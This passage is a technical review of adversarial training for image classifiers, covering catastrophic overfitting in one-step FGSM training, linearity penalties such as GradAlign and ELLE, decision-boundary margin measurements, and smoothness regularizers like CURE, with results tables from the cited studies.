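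Modern transformers can fail in the same way. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using FGSM from a random starting point near each image. At epoch 43, just before the collapse, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.8 points below that of the Swin they trained with a gradient penalty. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Swin networks have smooth activation functions, so the sharp corners of ReLU can't be the whole explanation.

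Some methods work at a small attack radius or over a short training run but collapse at a larger radius or over a longer run. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this "delayed catastrophic overfitting" in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*.

### Why a one-step attack can fail

FGSM takes a single step to the edge of the ball of allowed perturbations, where the loss would be highest if it were linear. In that case, training could reduce this maximum only by lowering the loss at the original image or making the slope gentler, and either change would make the network more robust. But a nonlinear loss can be low at the edge and still be high between the image and the edge.

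Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 + 12*t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the fraction of the full step. The loss is 0.1 at both the image (*t* = 0) and the FGSM example (*t* = 1). Halfway between them it is 3.1, above the two-class misclassification threshold of 0.69. FGSM training misses this peak, but PGD would find it because it takes smaller steps.

Researchers found this kind of distortion in real networks. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trace the collapse to training only on perturbations of the maximum size, which distorts the decision boundary and leaves the loss highly curved. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) report that FGSM training creates a new decision boundary along the attack direction, so a small perturbation can fool the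 network even when a larger one fails.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the loss of linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point η in the ball around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular and have a cosine of 0. A loss that is linear in the ball has a gradient alignment of 1. Multiplying a gradient by ten does not change its direction, so gradient alignment measures how much the loss bends, not how steep it is. It is also less sensitive to the scale of the logits than the Hessian norm or normalized curvature. With two classes, multiplying the logits by a positive number changes only the length of the loss gradient, so the alignment does not change.

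In the ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions. Pan's finer-grained measurements show that the attack weakened first. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only afterward.

Even a very small network's loss can become curved enough for catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, and one of the filters turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero after catastrophic overfitting, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for catastrophic overfitting.

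Andriushchenko and Flammarion also use linearity to explain why a random starting point helps. They argue that it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. To test this, they reduced the ordinary FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, without any randomness. When they stopped training before the collapse, the smaller step raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training was just as robust when they allowed only perturbations at the corners of the ball, where every pixel changes by the full ε.

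On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. On ImageNet at 6/255, a ResNet-50 trained with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while one trained with plain FGSM did not. This reversal is unexplained, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

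### Penalties on non-linearity

If bending makes the attack fail, a penalty on bending should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, a penalty that adds one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method, without early stopping. The table gives average accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the radius used in training.

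| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps + GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both radii. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain this, since the network trained with GradAlign at 8/255 kept 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

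The two-step PGD results suggest how linearity helps. At 8/255, two-step training did not collapse, and adding GradAlign didn't help. At 16/255, the average of 9.92% had a standard deviation of 14 points, so probably some runs collapsed and others didn't. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.80%. The penalty seems to help by keeping the training attack effective. It doesn't limit the slope, so training on adversarial examples still has to make the network less steep. These experiments support linearity as a condition for one-step training to work, but they don't show that linearity alone makes a network robust.

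GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. ELLE, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids this by penalizing the local linearity error, which can be computed from the loss at three points in the ball. ELLE took less than half as long as GradAlign and two other linearity penalties. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.78% with ELLE, 44.66% with GradAlign and 46.95% with ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, the figures were 18.28%, 17.46% and 24.77%, respectively.

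The penalties prevent the collapse, but one-step training still falls short of PGD training, especially at the larger radius. At 16/255, clean accuracy was almost the same with ELLE (59.73%) as with PGD training (59.64%), so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that both penalties measure linearity at random points, while PGD searches for the most damaging ones.

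Single-step training can avoid collapse even when the loss is somewhat nonlinear. During the first 15 epochs, plain FGSM training had about ten times the linearity error of ELLE but had not collapsed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore built an adaptive version of ELLE that applies the full penalty only when the error is unusually high, then gradually reduces the penalty. It reached 44.32% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, better than the constant penalty. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes, from experiments on a simple network, that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

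### Inducing the collapse with added features

The penalties show that bending of the loss is part of the failure, but not why it begins. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the training data. They added a faint, coarse pattern of light and dark to every CIFAR-10 image. The pattern depended only on the image's class and raised or lowered each pixel value by β. They then ran FGSM training with attack radii of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original images does not collapse.

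When β was much smaller than the attack radius, the network did not use the pattern and was about as robust as before. When β was much larger, the network could classify images robustly from the pattern alone. When β was close to the attack radius, robust accuracy fell to zero during training.

When the pattern and the attack have similar strengths, the pattern predicts the label well but does not always withstand the attack. Suppose β is 8/255 and the attack radius is 6/255. An attacker can weaken the added pattern to 2/255 but cannot reverse it. However, photographs contain coarse patterns of their own. If a photograph contains the opposite pattern at a strength of 3/255, the net strength is 5/255 before the attack and −1/255 after it. To be robust on such images, the network must also use the content of the photograph.

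To find out which information the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on the original photographs, on photographs with the correct patterns, and on photographs with another class's patterns. With β = 8/255 and an attack radius of 6/255, the PGD-trained network used both the photograph and the pattern, while the standard network used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it used only the pattern.

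Curvature rose steeply in the first epochs under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off with PGD but kept rising with FGSM until it was 100 times as high. To test whether the combination of features caused the rise, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from each photograph anything that resembled the added patterns. After this removal, a 6/255 attack on an 8/255 pattern always leaves 2/255, so the pattern alone is enough for robustness. Training did not collapse in any of the settings they tried, and curvature stayed low with both FGSM and PGD.

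"Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features" concludes that combining an easy pattern added to the photographs with their harder original content increases the curvature of the network's loss. PGD training limits this curvature, but FGSM training cannot. On this account, once FGSM no longer finds effective attacks, the training examples stop penalizing non-robust features, and the network drops the robust features and goes back to the easy pattern.

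The control experiment fits this explanation, but it also makes the task so easy that a linear classifier can solve it robustly. The low curvature could therefore reflect the easier task rather than the lack of interaction between features. Still, the PGD-trained network's curvature rose as it learned more about the photographs, which shows that adversarial training does not simply push curvature as low as possible.

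Some evidence suggests that ordinary collapses work similarly. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature followed a similar course. Removing fine detail from the images prevented the collapse at this radius, even though the training did not penalize non-linearity. FGSM training reached 47.0% robust accuracy on the filtered images and 0.0% on the originals, while PGD training on the filtered images reached 49.7%. But filtering did not help at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

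### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that during a collapse on unmodified data, the network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. The paper compares networks before and after the collapse, so it doesn't show whether the forgetting causes the collapse or results from it.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a learned association between a small trigger pattern and a class. It reports that collapsed networks have universal triggers that distinguish the classes. If FGSM perturbations act as triggers, they could help the network recognize the correct class instead of hiding it. This is compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results, in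 which the collapsed ResNet-18 had 86.7% accuracy under FGSM, while networks trained in the same way averaged 85.2% on unmodified images. One remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is to limit unusually large weights, which resemble the oversized edge-detecting filter in the four-filter network.

Pan disputes another part of the usual explanation, that the collapse lowers the training loss. At twelve points in training, before and after a collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the network's weights to its current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but on the paths after the collapse the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Pan infers that the training loss does not pull the weights back towards the robust solution, so they can drift away from it.

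This comparison may miss a fall in the training loss. The averaged weights often perform better than the current ones, so the loss at the current weights could drop during the collapse without the drop appearing along the path. A flat training loss is also hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which suggests that something other than random noise drives it.

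Even if Pan is right about the training loss, non-linearity can still be the reason the attack fails. Pan's account changes the explanation of how the weights reach a region where the loss bends sharply. Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops. This failed with plain FGSM training, but it prevented a lasting collapse in every run when combined with a penalty on the difference between the logits of clean and attacked images. Like TRADES, that penalty directly encourages smoothness.

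## Distance to the decision boundary

In a recent CIFAR-10 measurement, the decision boundary was seven or eight times as far from a typical test image in a robust model as in a standard one. Larger input margins can't explain robustness, because the two are the same thing measured differently. Measuring margins can still show in which directions the boundary has moved, around which images, and how much the move reduced clean accuracy.

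### Robust accuracy as a distribution of margins

Let *M*(*x*) be the input margin of a correctly classified image *x*, its distance to the nearest misclassified point. An attacker with radius ε can succeed only if the margin is no larger than ε. Therefore

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \text{share of images classified correctly with } M(x) > \varepsilon$$

This means that robust accuracy at several radii reveals how the margins are distributed. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, give the accuracy of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at five ℓ∞ radii. Subtracting each figure from the one before it gives the share of test images in each range of margins:

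| Input margin | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None (misclassified without an attack) | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Up to 2/255 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| 8/255 to 12/255 | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| 12/255 to 16/255 | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Above 16/255 | 16.1% | 21.6% |

The margins don't cluster just above the usual radius of 8/255. They range from almost nothing to more than twice that radius. TRADES misclassifies more images without an attack, but it also has more images with very large margins. As a result, adversarial training has the higher robust accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255, and TRADES has the higher one from 8/255 upwards. (AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so some true margins are smaller than the table implies.)

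### Upper and lower bounds on the margin

Computing the exact margin of a deep network is intractable, so researchers bound it. The margin is at most the length of any successful adversarial perturbation, so attacks that look for the shortest one, such as DeepFool and FAB, give upper bounds.

DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point. If the correct class scores 1 higher than another class and that gap has a slope of 5, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is 0.2. A third class may score 2 lower than the correct class, but if that gap has a slope of 20, the estimated distance to its boundary is only 0.1. DeepFool steps towards the nearer boundary, then recomputes the slopes.

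DeepFool's search can miss a closer boundary. Suppose the predicted class's lead over another class falls steadily in one direction and reaches zero at distance 1. In another direction, the lead is flat at first, then drops to zero at distance 0.3. The slope at the image doesn't reflect this drop, so DeepFool returns 1 although the margin is at most 0.3. Such errors should be more common in standard models, whose loss curves more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their ResNet-18 with DeepFool and twenty-step PGD. Before fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the model's accuracy was 10.8 points higher under DeepFool than under PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 0.6 points higher. DeepFool may therefore overestimate margins more for standard models than for adversarially trained ones, and so understate how much adversarial training increases them.

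A lower bound on the distance requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below some length changes the predicted class. Dividing the logit gap by a proven Lipschitz bound gives such a length, and the quadratic curvature bound would give another if the loss were quadratic. The true distance lies between the certified length and the length of the shortest known attack. The comparisons below all use attacks, so every distance is an upper bound.

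### Ten perpendicular directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared standard CIFAR-10 networks with networks trained on adversarial examples of ℓ2 radius 0.5, using 100 test images that both kinds classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on.

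They report the results as accuracies, scaled by each network's clean accuracy. Dividing by the clean accuracy recovers the number of images, out of 100, that were still correctly classified at each distance in the first and tenth directions:

| ℓ2 distance | Standard, 1st | Robust, 1st | Standard, 10th | Robust, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
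| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median margin of about 0.11 for the standard network and 0.84 for the robust one. In the tenth direction, the medians are about 0.17 and 1.5. Adversarial training therefore moved the boundary outward by a similar factor in both directions, rather than only blocking the easiest attack. In both networks, the boundary is less than twice as far away in the tenth direction as in the first, so an attacker has many directions that work nearly as well as the best one.

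Paiton and colleagues found 50 such directions for every image. They also tested random directions within the spaces these perturbations span, and the distance to the boundary generally grew smoothly as they added dimensions. They take this as evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points.

They also measured the boundary's curvature at 50 of the images and found the boundary flatter in the robust network. Unlike the normalized curvature of the loss, this curvature doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The larger margins may still explain some of the flattening, because where a boundary wraps around an image, its radius of curvature at the nearest point can't be smaller than the margin. Otherwise, some other boundary point would be nearer.

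For eight of the ten classes (all but birds and ships), the adversarial examples around an image were also spread more evenly over the other classes in the robust network. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness to the boundary and similarity of meaning.

### Margins by frequency

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the picture (low frequencies) to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested which of these patterns a network depends on. They restricted DeepFool to one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured the margin, which is the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the prediction. If the margin in a band is small,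 a slight change to those patterns can change the prediction.

The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where only one direction distinguished the two classes and the rest contained noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, but 12.4 when the search could combine all the other directions. In a random three-dimensional subspace that excluded the useful direction, it was 102. The network's boundary lay mainly across the useful direction.

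The main comparison used three pairs of networks:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, robust | ℓ2 training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% | 3 |

The standard MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones. The standard CIFAR-10 network had similar margins at all frequencies. Adversarial training increased the margins on all three datasets, with the largest increases at high frequencies.

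That result is less surprising for MNIST and ImageNet, because if every margin grew by the same factor, the largest margins would gain the most. But the CIFAR-10 margins started out roughly equal, so growth by the same factor would have kept them roughly equal. A general reduction in slope therefore can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, and the network must have lost sensitivity to fine patterns in particular.

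More experiments link the margins to the data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every training image, the pattern of margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too, so the architecture alone does not determine it. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It became nearly insensitive to fine patterns, with margins above 5.05 in the highest frequency band for 95% of the test images, yet it still reached 89.67% accuracy on unfiltered images. The network trained on the original images reached only 27.45% on filtered ones, so it evidently relied on fine detail that it mostly did not need.

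On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in adversarial training consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, so the training did not achieve its effect by perturbing the fine patterns directly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that slightly shifting the training points in one direction can make a network stop using a feature in a perpendicular direction. They demonstrated this on artificial data with two usable features, a simple one of adjustable size and a larger one that required a complicated boundary. When the simple feature's size was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to using only that feature, so its margin along the other direction changed drastically. The experiment shows that such switches can happen, but it is only an analogy for photographs, where nobody knows the features in advance.

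The boundary can also change around only a few images. Another experiment replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with their DeepFool examples and continued training a standard ResNet-18. Clean accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but it did not change as dramatically around 1,000 unmodified training images.

### Margins during training

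*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, in standard networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The average margin rose sharply during the first epoch and then declined, even while test error was still falling. Margins were measured by running DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after every epoch, and were about the same on both sets.

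They then replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average margin stayed relatively high, declining only slightly and later than before. On MNIST it rose somewhat, and the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice that of the standard network. Since the architectures were the same, a lack of capacity can't explain the decline under standard training. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because test error was improving.

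Mickisch and colleagues do not determine the cause, but such a decline is possible because cross-entropy depends on the logit gap rather than on distance. Suppose an image has a logit gap of 2 and the gap has a slope of 10, so the margin is about 0.2. If training raises the gap to 10 and the slope to 100, the loss falls from 0.13 to about 0.00005 while the margin halves to about 0.1. Adversarial training penalizes this change once the boundary enters the perturbation ball around the image.

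Averages can also hide opposite trends. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that training increases the smallest margin but decreases the average. For example, three images might start with margins of 0.05, 1 and 1.2 and end with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which doubles the smallest margin but lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.2. Mickisch and colleagues' averages also include misclassified images, which lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training.

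Xu and colleagues looked at what a single update of adversarial training does to each image. Let *x̂* be the nearest boundary point, where the logit gap is zero. If an update raises the gap at *x̂* to 0.01, that point is now classified correctly and the boundary has moved outward. How far depends on the slope of the gap there. With a slope of 2, the boundary moves by about 0.005. In general,

$$\text{speed of the boundary} = \frac{\text{rate of change of the gap at } \hat{x}}{\text{slope of the gap at } \hat{x}}$$

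where the slope is the dual norm of the gap's input gradient, and a negative speed means that the boundary is approaching the image. The formula also shows a practical effect of smoothness: where the gap is less steep, the same change in the logits moves the boundary further.

One experiment applied a single update of PGD training at 8/255 to two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one standard and one already fairly robust. Of the correctly classified images in the batch with margins under 8/255, 28.8% in the standard network and 29.4% in the robust one ended up closer to the decision boundary. The update made these images more vulnerable even though it was computed from them.

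This result comes from one batch, so it doesn't show that the same images keep losing margin over a whole run. Some conflict is also expected when all the images share one set of weights. To reduce it, Xu and colleagues propose DyART, which trains directly on estimated margins and gives the smallest ones the most weight. In the standard network, DyART lowered the share of approaching boundaries from 29.2% to 15.3% among images with margins below 4/255.

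Over full training runs, DyART had almost the same clean accuracy as adversarial training (85.55% against 85.65%) and higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (54.69% against 53.20%). Its gain in robust accuracy over adversarial training was only 0.13 points at 2/255, compared with 4.67 points at 16/255. This is odd because DyART is meant to protect the most vulnerable images, and it leaves doubt about whether the conflicting movements were what limited adversarial training.

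### Excessive margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, report that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and that this reduces clean accuracy.

Suppose the images of class A lie at 0 on a line. Most images of class B lie at 1, but a few unusual ones lie at 0.3, and the attack radius is 0.1. Any boundary between 0.1 and 0.2 classifies every image correctly and robustly. A boundary at 0.5 gives class A five times the margin it needs, but it misclassifies the unusual images of class B. If those images are missing from the training set, nothing in the training objective moves the boundary back toward class A.

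A larger training radius seems to make the problem worse. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that more images acquire excessive margin as the radius grows, especially those near the boundary.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested their explanation with Helper-based Adversarial Training, which adds deliberately mislabelled training examples to limit excess margin. They report notably higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. This supports their explanation better than a correlation between large margins and low accuracy would, though the extra examples could also improve accuracy in some other way.

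Excessive margin is hard to detect from robust accuracy, which depends only on the shortest distance to the boundary. An image may have a margin of 8/255 in one direction and a far larger margin than necessary in another. The share of images with margins above 16/255, which is 16.1% in the first table, is therefore a poor measure of how common excessive margin is.

### How much room the data leave

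Robust models might have lower clean accuracy simply because the classes are too close together. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
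| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

(The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.)

A boundary halfway between the two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes would be 0.106, or about 27/255, from each. A classifier could therefore have a margin more than three times the usual radius around every training image. Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network had margins above 16/255 on only 16.1% of test images.

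The classifier that Yang and colleagues construct to prove their existence theorem guarantees the largest distance to the decision boundary that the separation between classes allows. It computes the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. An image of a dog is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 0.212 from every other class. Moving the image by *d* raises its distance to the dogs to at most *d* and lowers its distance to any other class by at most *d*, so no other class can be as close as the dogs until *d* reaches 0.106.

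This means class overlap doesn't prevent a network from fitting these training images robustly, but it doesn't show that a network can learn to classify new images robustly.

The constructed classifier measures distances to every possible member of each class, including images nobody has collected, but a real learner has only the training set. Suppose a new photograph of a dog is 0.25 from the nearest training image of a cat and 0.30 from the nearest training image of a dog. It passes the separation test, because no image of another class is closer than 0.220, but a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would label it a cat. This can happen because the separation figures give a minimum distance from an image to other classes but no maximum distance to the nearest training image of its own class.

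Yang and colleagues found that their robust networks did far better on training images than on test images. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent. Their measurements support this for fitting a fixed set of images, but pixel distances between classes can't show how many training images a network would need to place its boundary equally well around new ones.

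## Training for smoothness without adversarial examples

If adversarial training makes networks robust by making them smooth, then networks made smooth in other ways should be robust too. Several groups have tested this by penalizing slope or curvature during training instead of using adversarial examples. The most successful penalty gave an ImageNet transformer a robust accuracy of 51.58%, against 56.12% for adversarial training. Penalties that lower curvature but not slope add very little robustness. These results are good evidence that smoothness is closely tied to robustness, but they don't show that smoothness is the cause, because a smoothness penalty can also change which features a network uses.

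### The argument from intervention

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued in 2018 that smoothness is a cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces. Adversarial training makes a network smoother, and making a network smoother by other means also makes it robust. If smoothness were only a by-product, inducing it on its own would not make a network robust, so they call it a "driving effect" of adversarial training.

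The earlier measurements support the first premise well. The second needs more care because it is a matter of degree. If a penalty made a network as smooth as adversarial training does but only half as robust, something besides smoothness would have to account for the other half of the robustness. The conclusion also holds only if the penalty changes nothing relevant except smoothness.

Dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes the slopes smaller and leaves the features unchanged, but it doesn't remove any adversarial examples. A penalty that a network could satisfy just by shrinking its logits would therefore be useless against them. In practice, the cross-entropy loss limits this shrinking, because small logits mean low confidence and a higher loss.

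### Curvature regularization

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed curvature regularization (CURE) to test their argument. CURE fine-tunes a standard network with a penalty on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian *H*. This sum equals the average of ‖*Hz*‖² over random vectors *z* whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For example, if the loss has curvature 6 along one pixel and 0.02 along another, *Hz* is (6*z*₁, 0.02*z*₂), and its squared length averages 36 + 0.0004, the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

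Averaging over many random directions would be slow, because each one needs another backward pass. It would also waste most of the computation, since only a few eigenvalues are large. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 captures on average only 1/3,072 of the squared curvature along any one eigenvector. CURE therefore uses a single direction in which the loss usually bends strongly, given by the signs of the gradient. It estimates *Hz* from the difference between two gradients a distance *h* apart, which gives the training objective

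$$L(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|}$$

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the network's curvature profile looked very similar to that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. The sum of squared eigenvalues over all directions also fell, although the penalty covers only one direction per image.

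The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a twenty-step PGD attack at a radius of 8/255.

| Training method | ResNet-18: clean | WideResNet: clean | ResNet-18: PGD-20 | WideResNet: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as comparable to adversarial training. That description is roughly fair for the wide network, where about half the difference in robust accuracy comes from CURE's lower clean accuracy. It is less fair for the ResNet-18, which kept 45% of its correctly classified images under attack with CURE and 55% with adversarial training. On SVHN, at a radius of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%.

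The baselines are also weak by later standards. They are taken from other researchers' publications, and the CIFAR-10 figures come from Mądry and colleagues. By 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD to 50.04% robust accuracy, under a stronger attack than the one in the table. CURE's robust accuracy is about 14 points lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE may fall short because it ignores effects beyond second order, or because they did not find the best values of γ and *h*.

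Gradient masking probably doesn't explain CURE's success. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from random changes to the image, was weaker than PGD and left accuracy at 44.5%. But these checks are older than AutoAttack, which lowered the published accuracy of 48 of 49 deterministic defences, and by more than ten points in 13 of them, according to Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. CURE's true robust accuracy is therefore probably somewhat below 41.1%.

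A more serious doubt is whether CURE avoids adversarial examples. The point *x* + *hz* lies in exactly the direction of an FGSM attack. The step has an ℓ2 length of 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values, so each value moves by 0.027. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say their pixel values run from 0 to 255, which would make the step about 300 times smaller than the attack radius. But they also say they chose a finite step to capture larger-scale changes in the gradient, and 0.027 brightness levels seems too small for that. If the scale instead runs from 0 to 1, the step would be 6.9/255 per value, and CURE would evaluate the gradient very close to an FGSM example in every update.

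Even then, CURE would differ from FGSM training, because it penalizes the change in the gradient at that point rather than the loss there. FGSM training with GradAlign, which combines one-step adversarial examples with a linearity penalty, reached 47.58% accuracy on a ResNet-18, 11 points more than CURE, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. The training recipes differ, but the comparison suggests that adversarial examples add robustness that a curvature penalty doesn't.

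### Slope and curvature penalized separately

CURE doesn't isolate the effect of curvature either, because its penalty favours small gradients as well as low curvature. The penalty depends on the difference between two gradients of the loss, and halving the loss everywhere would halve that difference. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues on CIFAR-100, CURE lowered the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.9, and penalising the gradient directly lowered it by the same amount.

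They also built a network that separates the two properties. It lowers curvature through the network's design and a penalty on its parameters, without computing any Hessian. If each layer of a network bends little and stretches its input little, the whole network can't bend much. The convolutional and fully connected layers therefore have a spectral norm of exactly 1, and a learned limit caps the scaling in each batch normalization layer. The activation function is a shifted softplus:

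$$s(x;\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}$$

The activation function is practically a ReLU when β is very large, and it becomes the straight line *x*/2 as β approaches zero. Its normalized curvature never exceeds β, so training penalizes the β of every layer and the batch normalization limits. If both penalties reached zero, the network would be linear.

The table shows the average gradient norm and normalized curvature on CIFAR-100 test images, and accuracy under PGD at two ℓ2 radii. Every network has a clean accuracy between 76% and 78%. The second row shows an earlier method that combines softplus activations with weight decay.

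| Training method | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy, radius 0.05 | Accuracy, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 60.9% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 69.5 | 61.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 71.9% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 71.4% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 72.7% | 42.7% |
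| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 72.8% | 45.0% |

Softplus with weight decay and the low-curvature design both cut normalized curvature to about a quarter without changing the gradient norm much, but neither made the network much more robust. At a radius of 0.2, the first raised accuracy by 0.1 points and the second by 1.6. Every method that roughly halved the gradient norm raised accuracy at that radius by at least 22 points. CURE is one of these methods, so its robustness probably comes more from the lower gradient norm than from the lower curvature.

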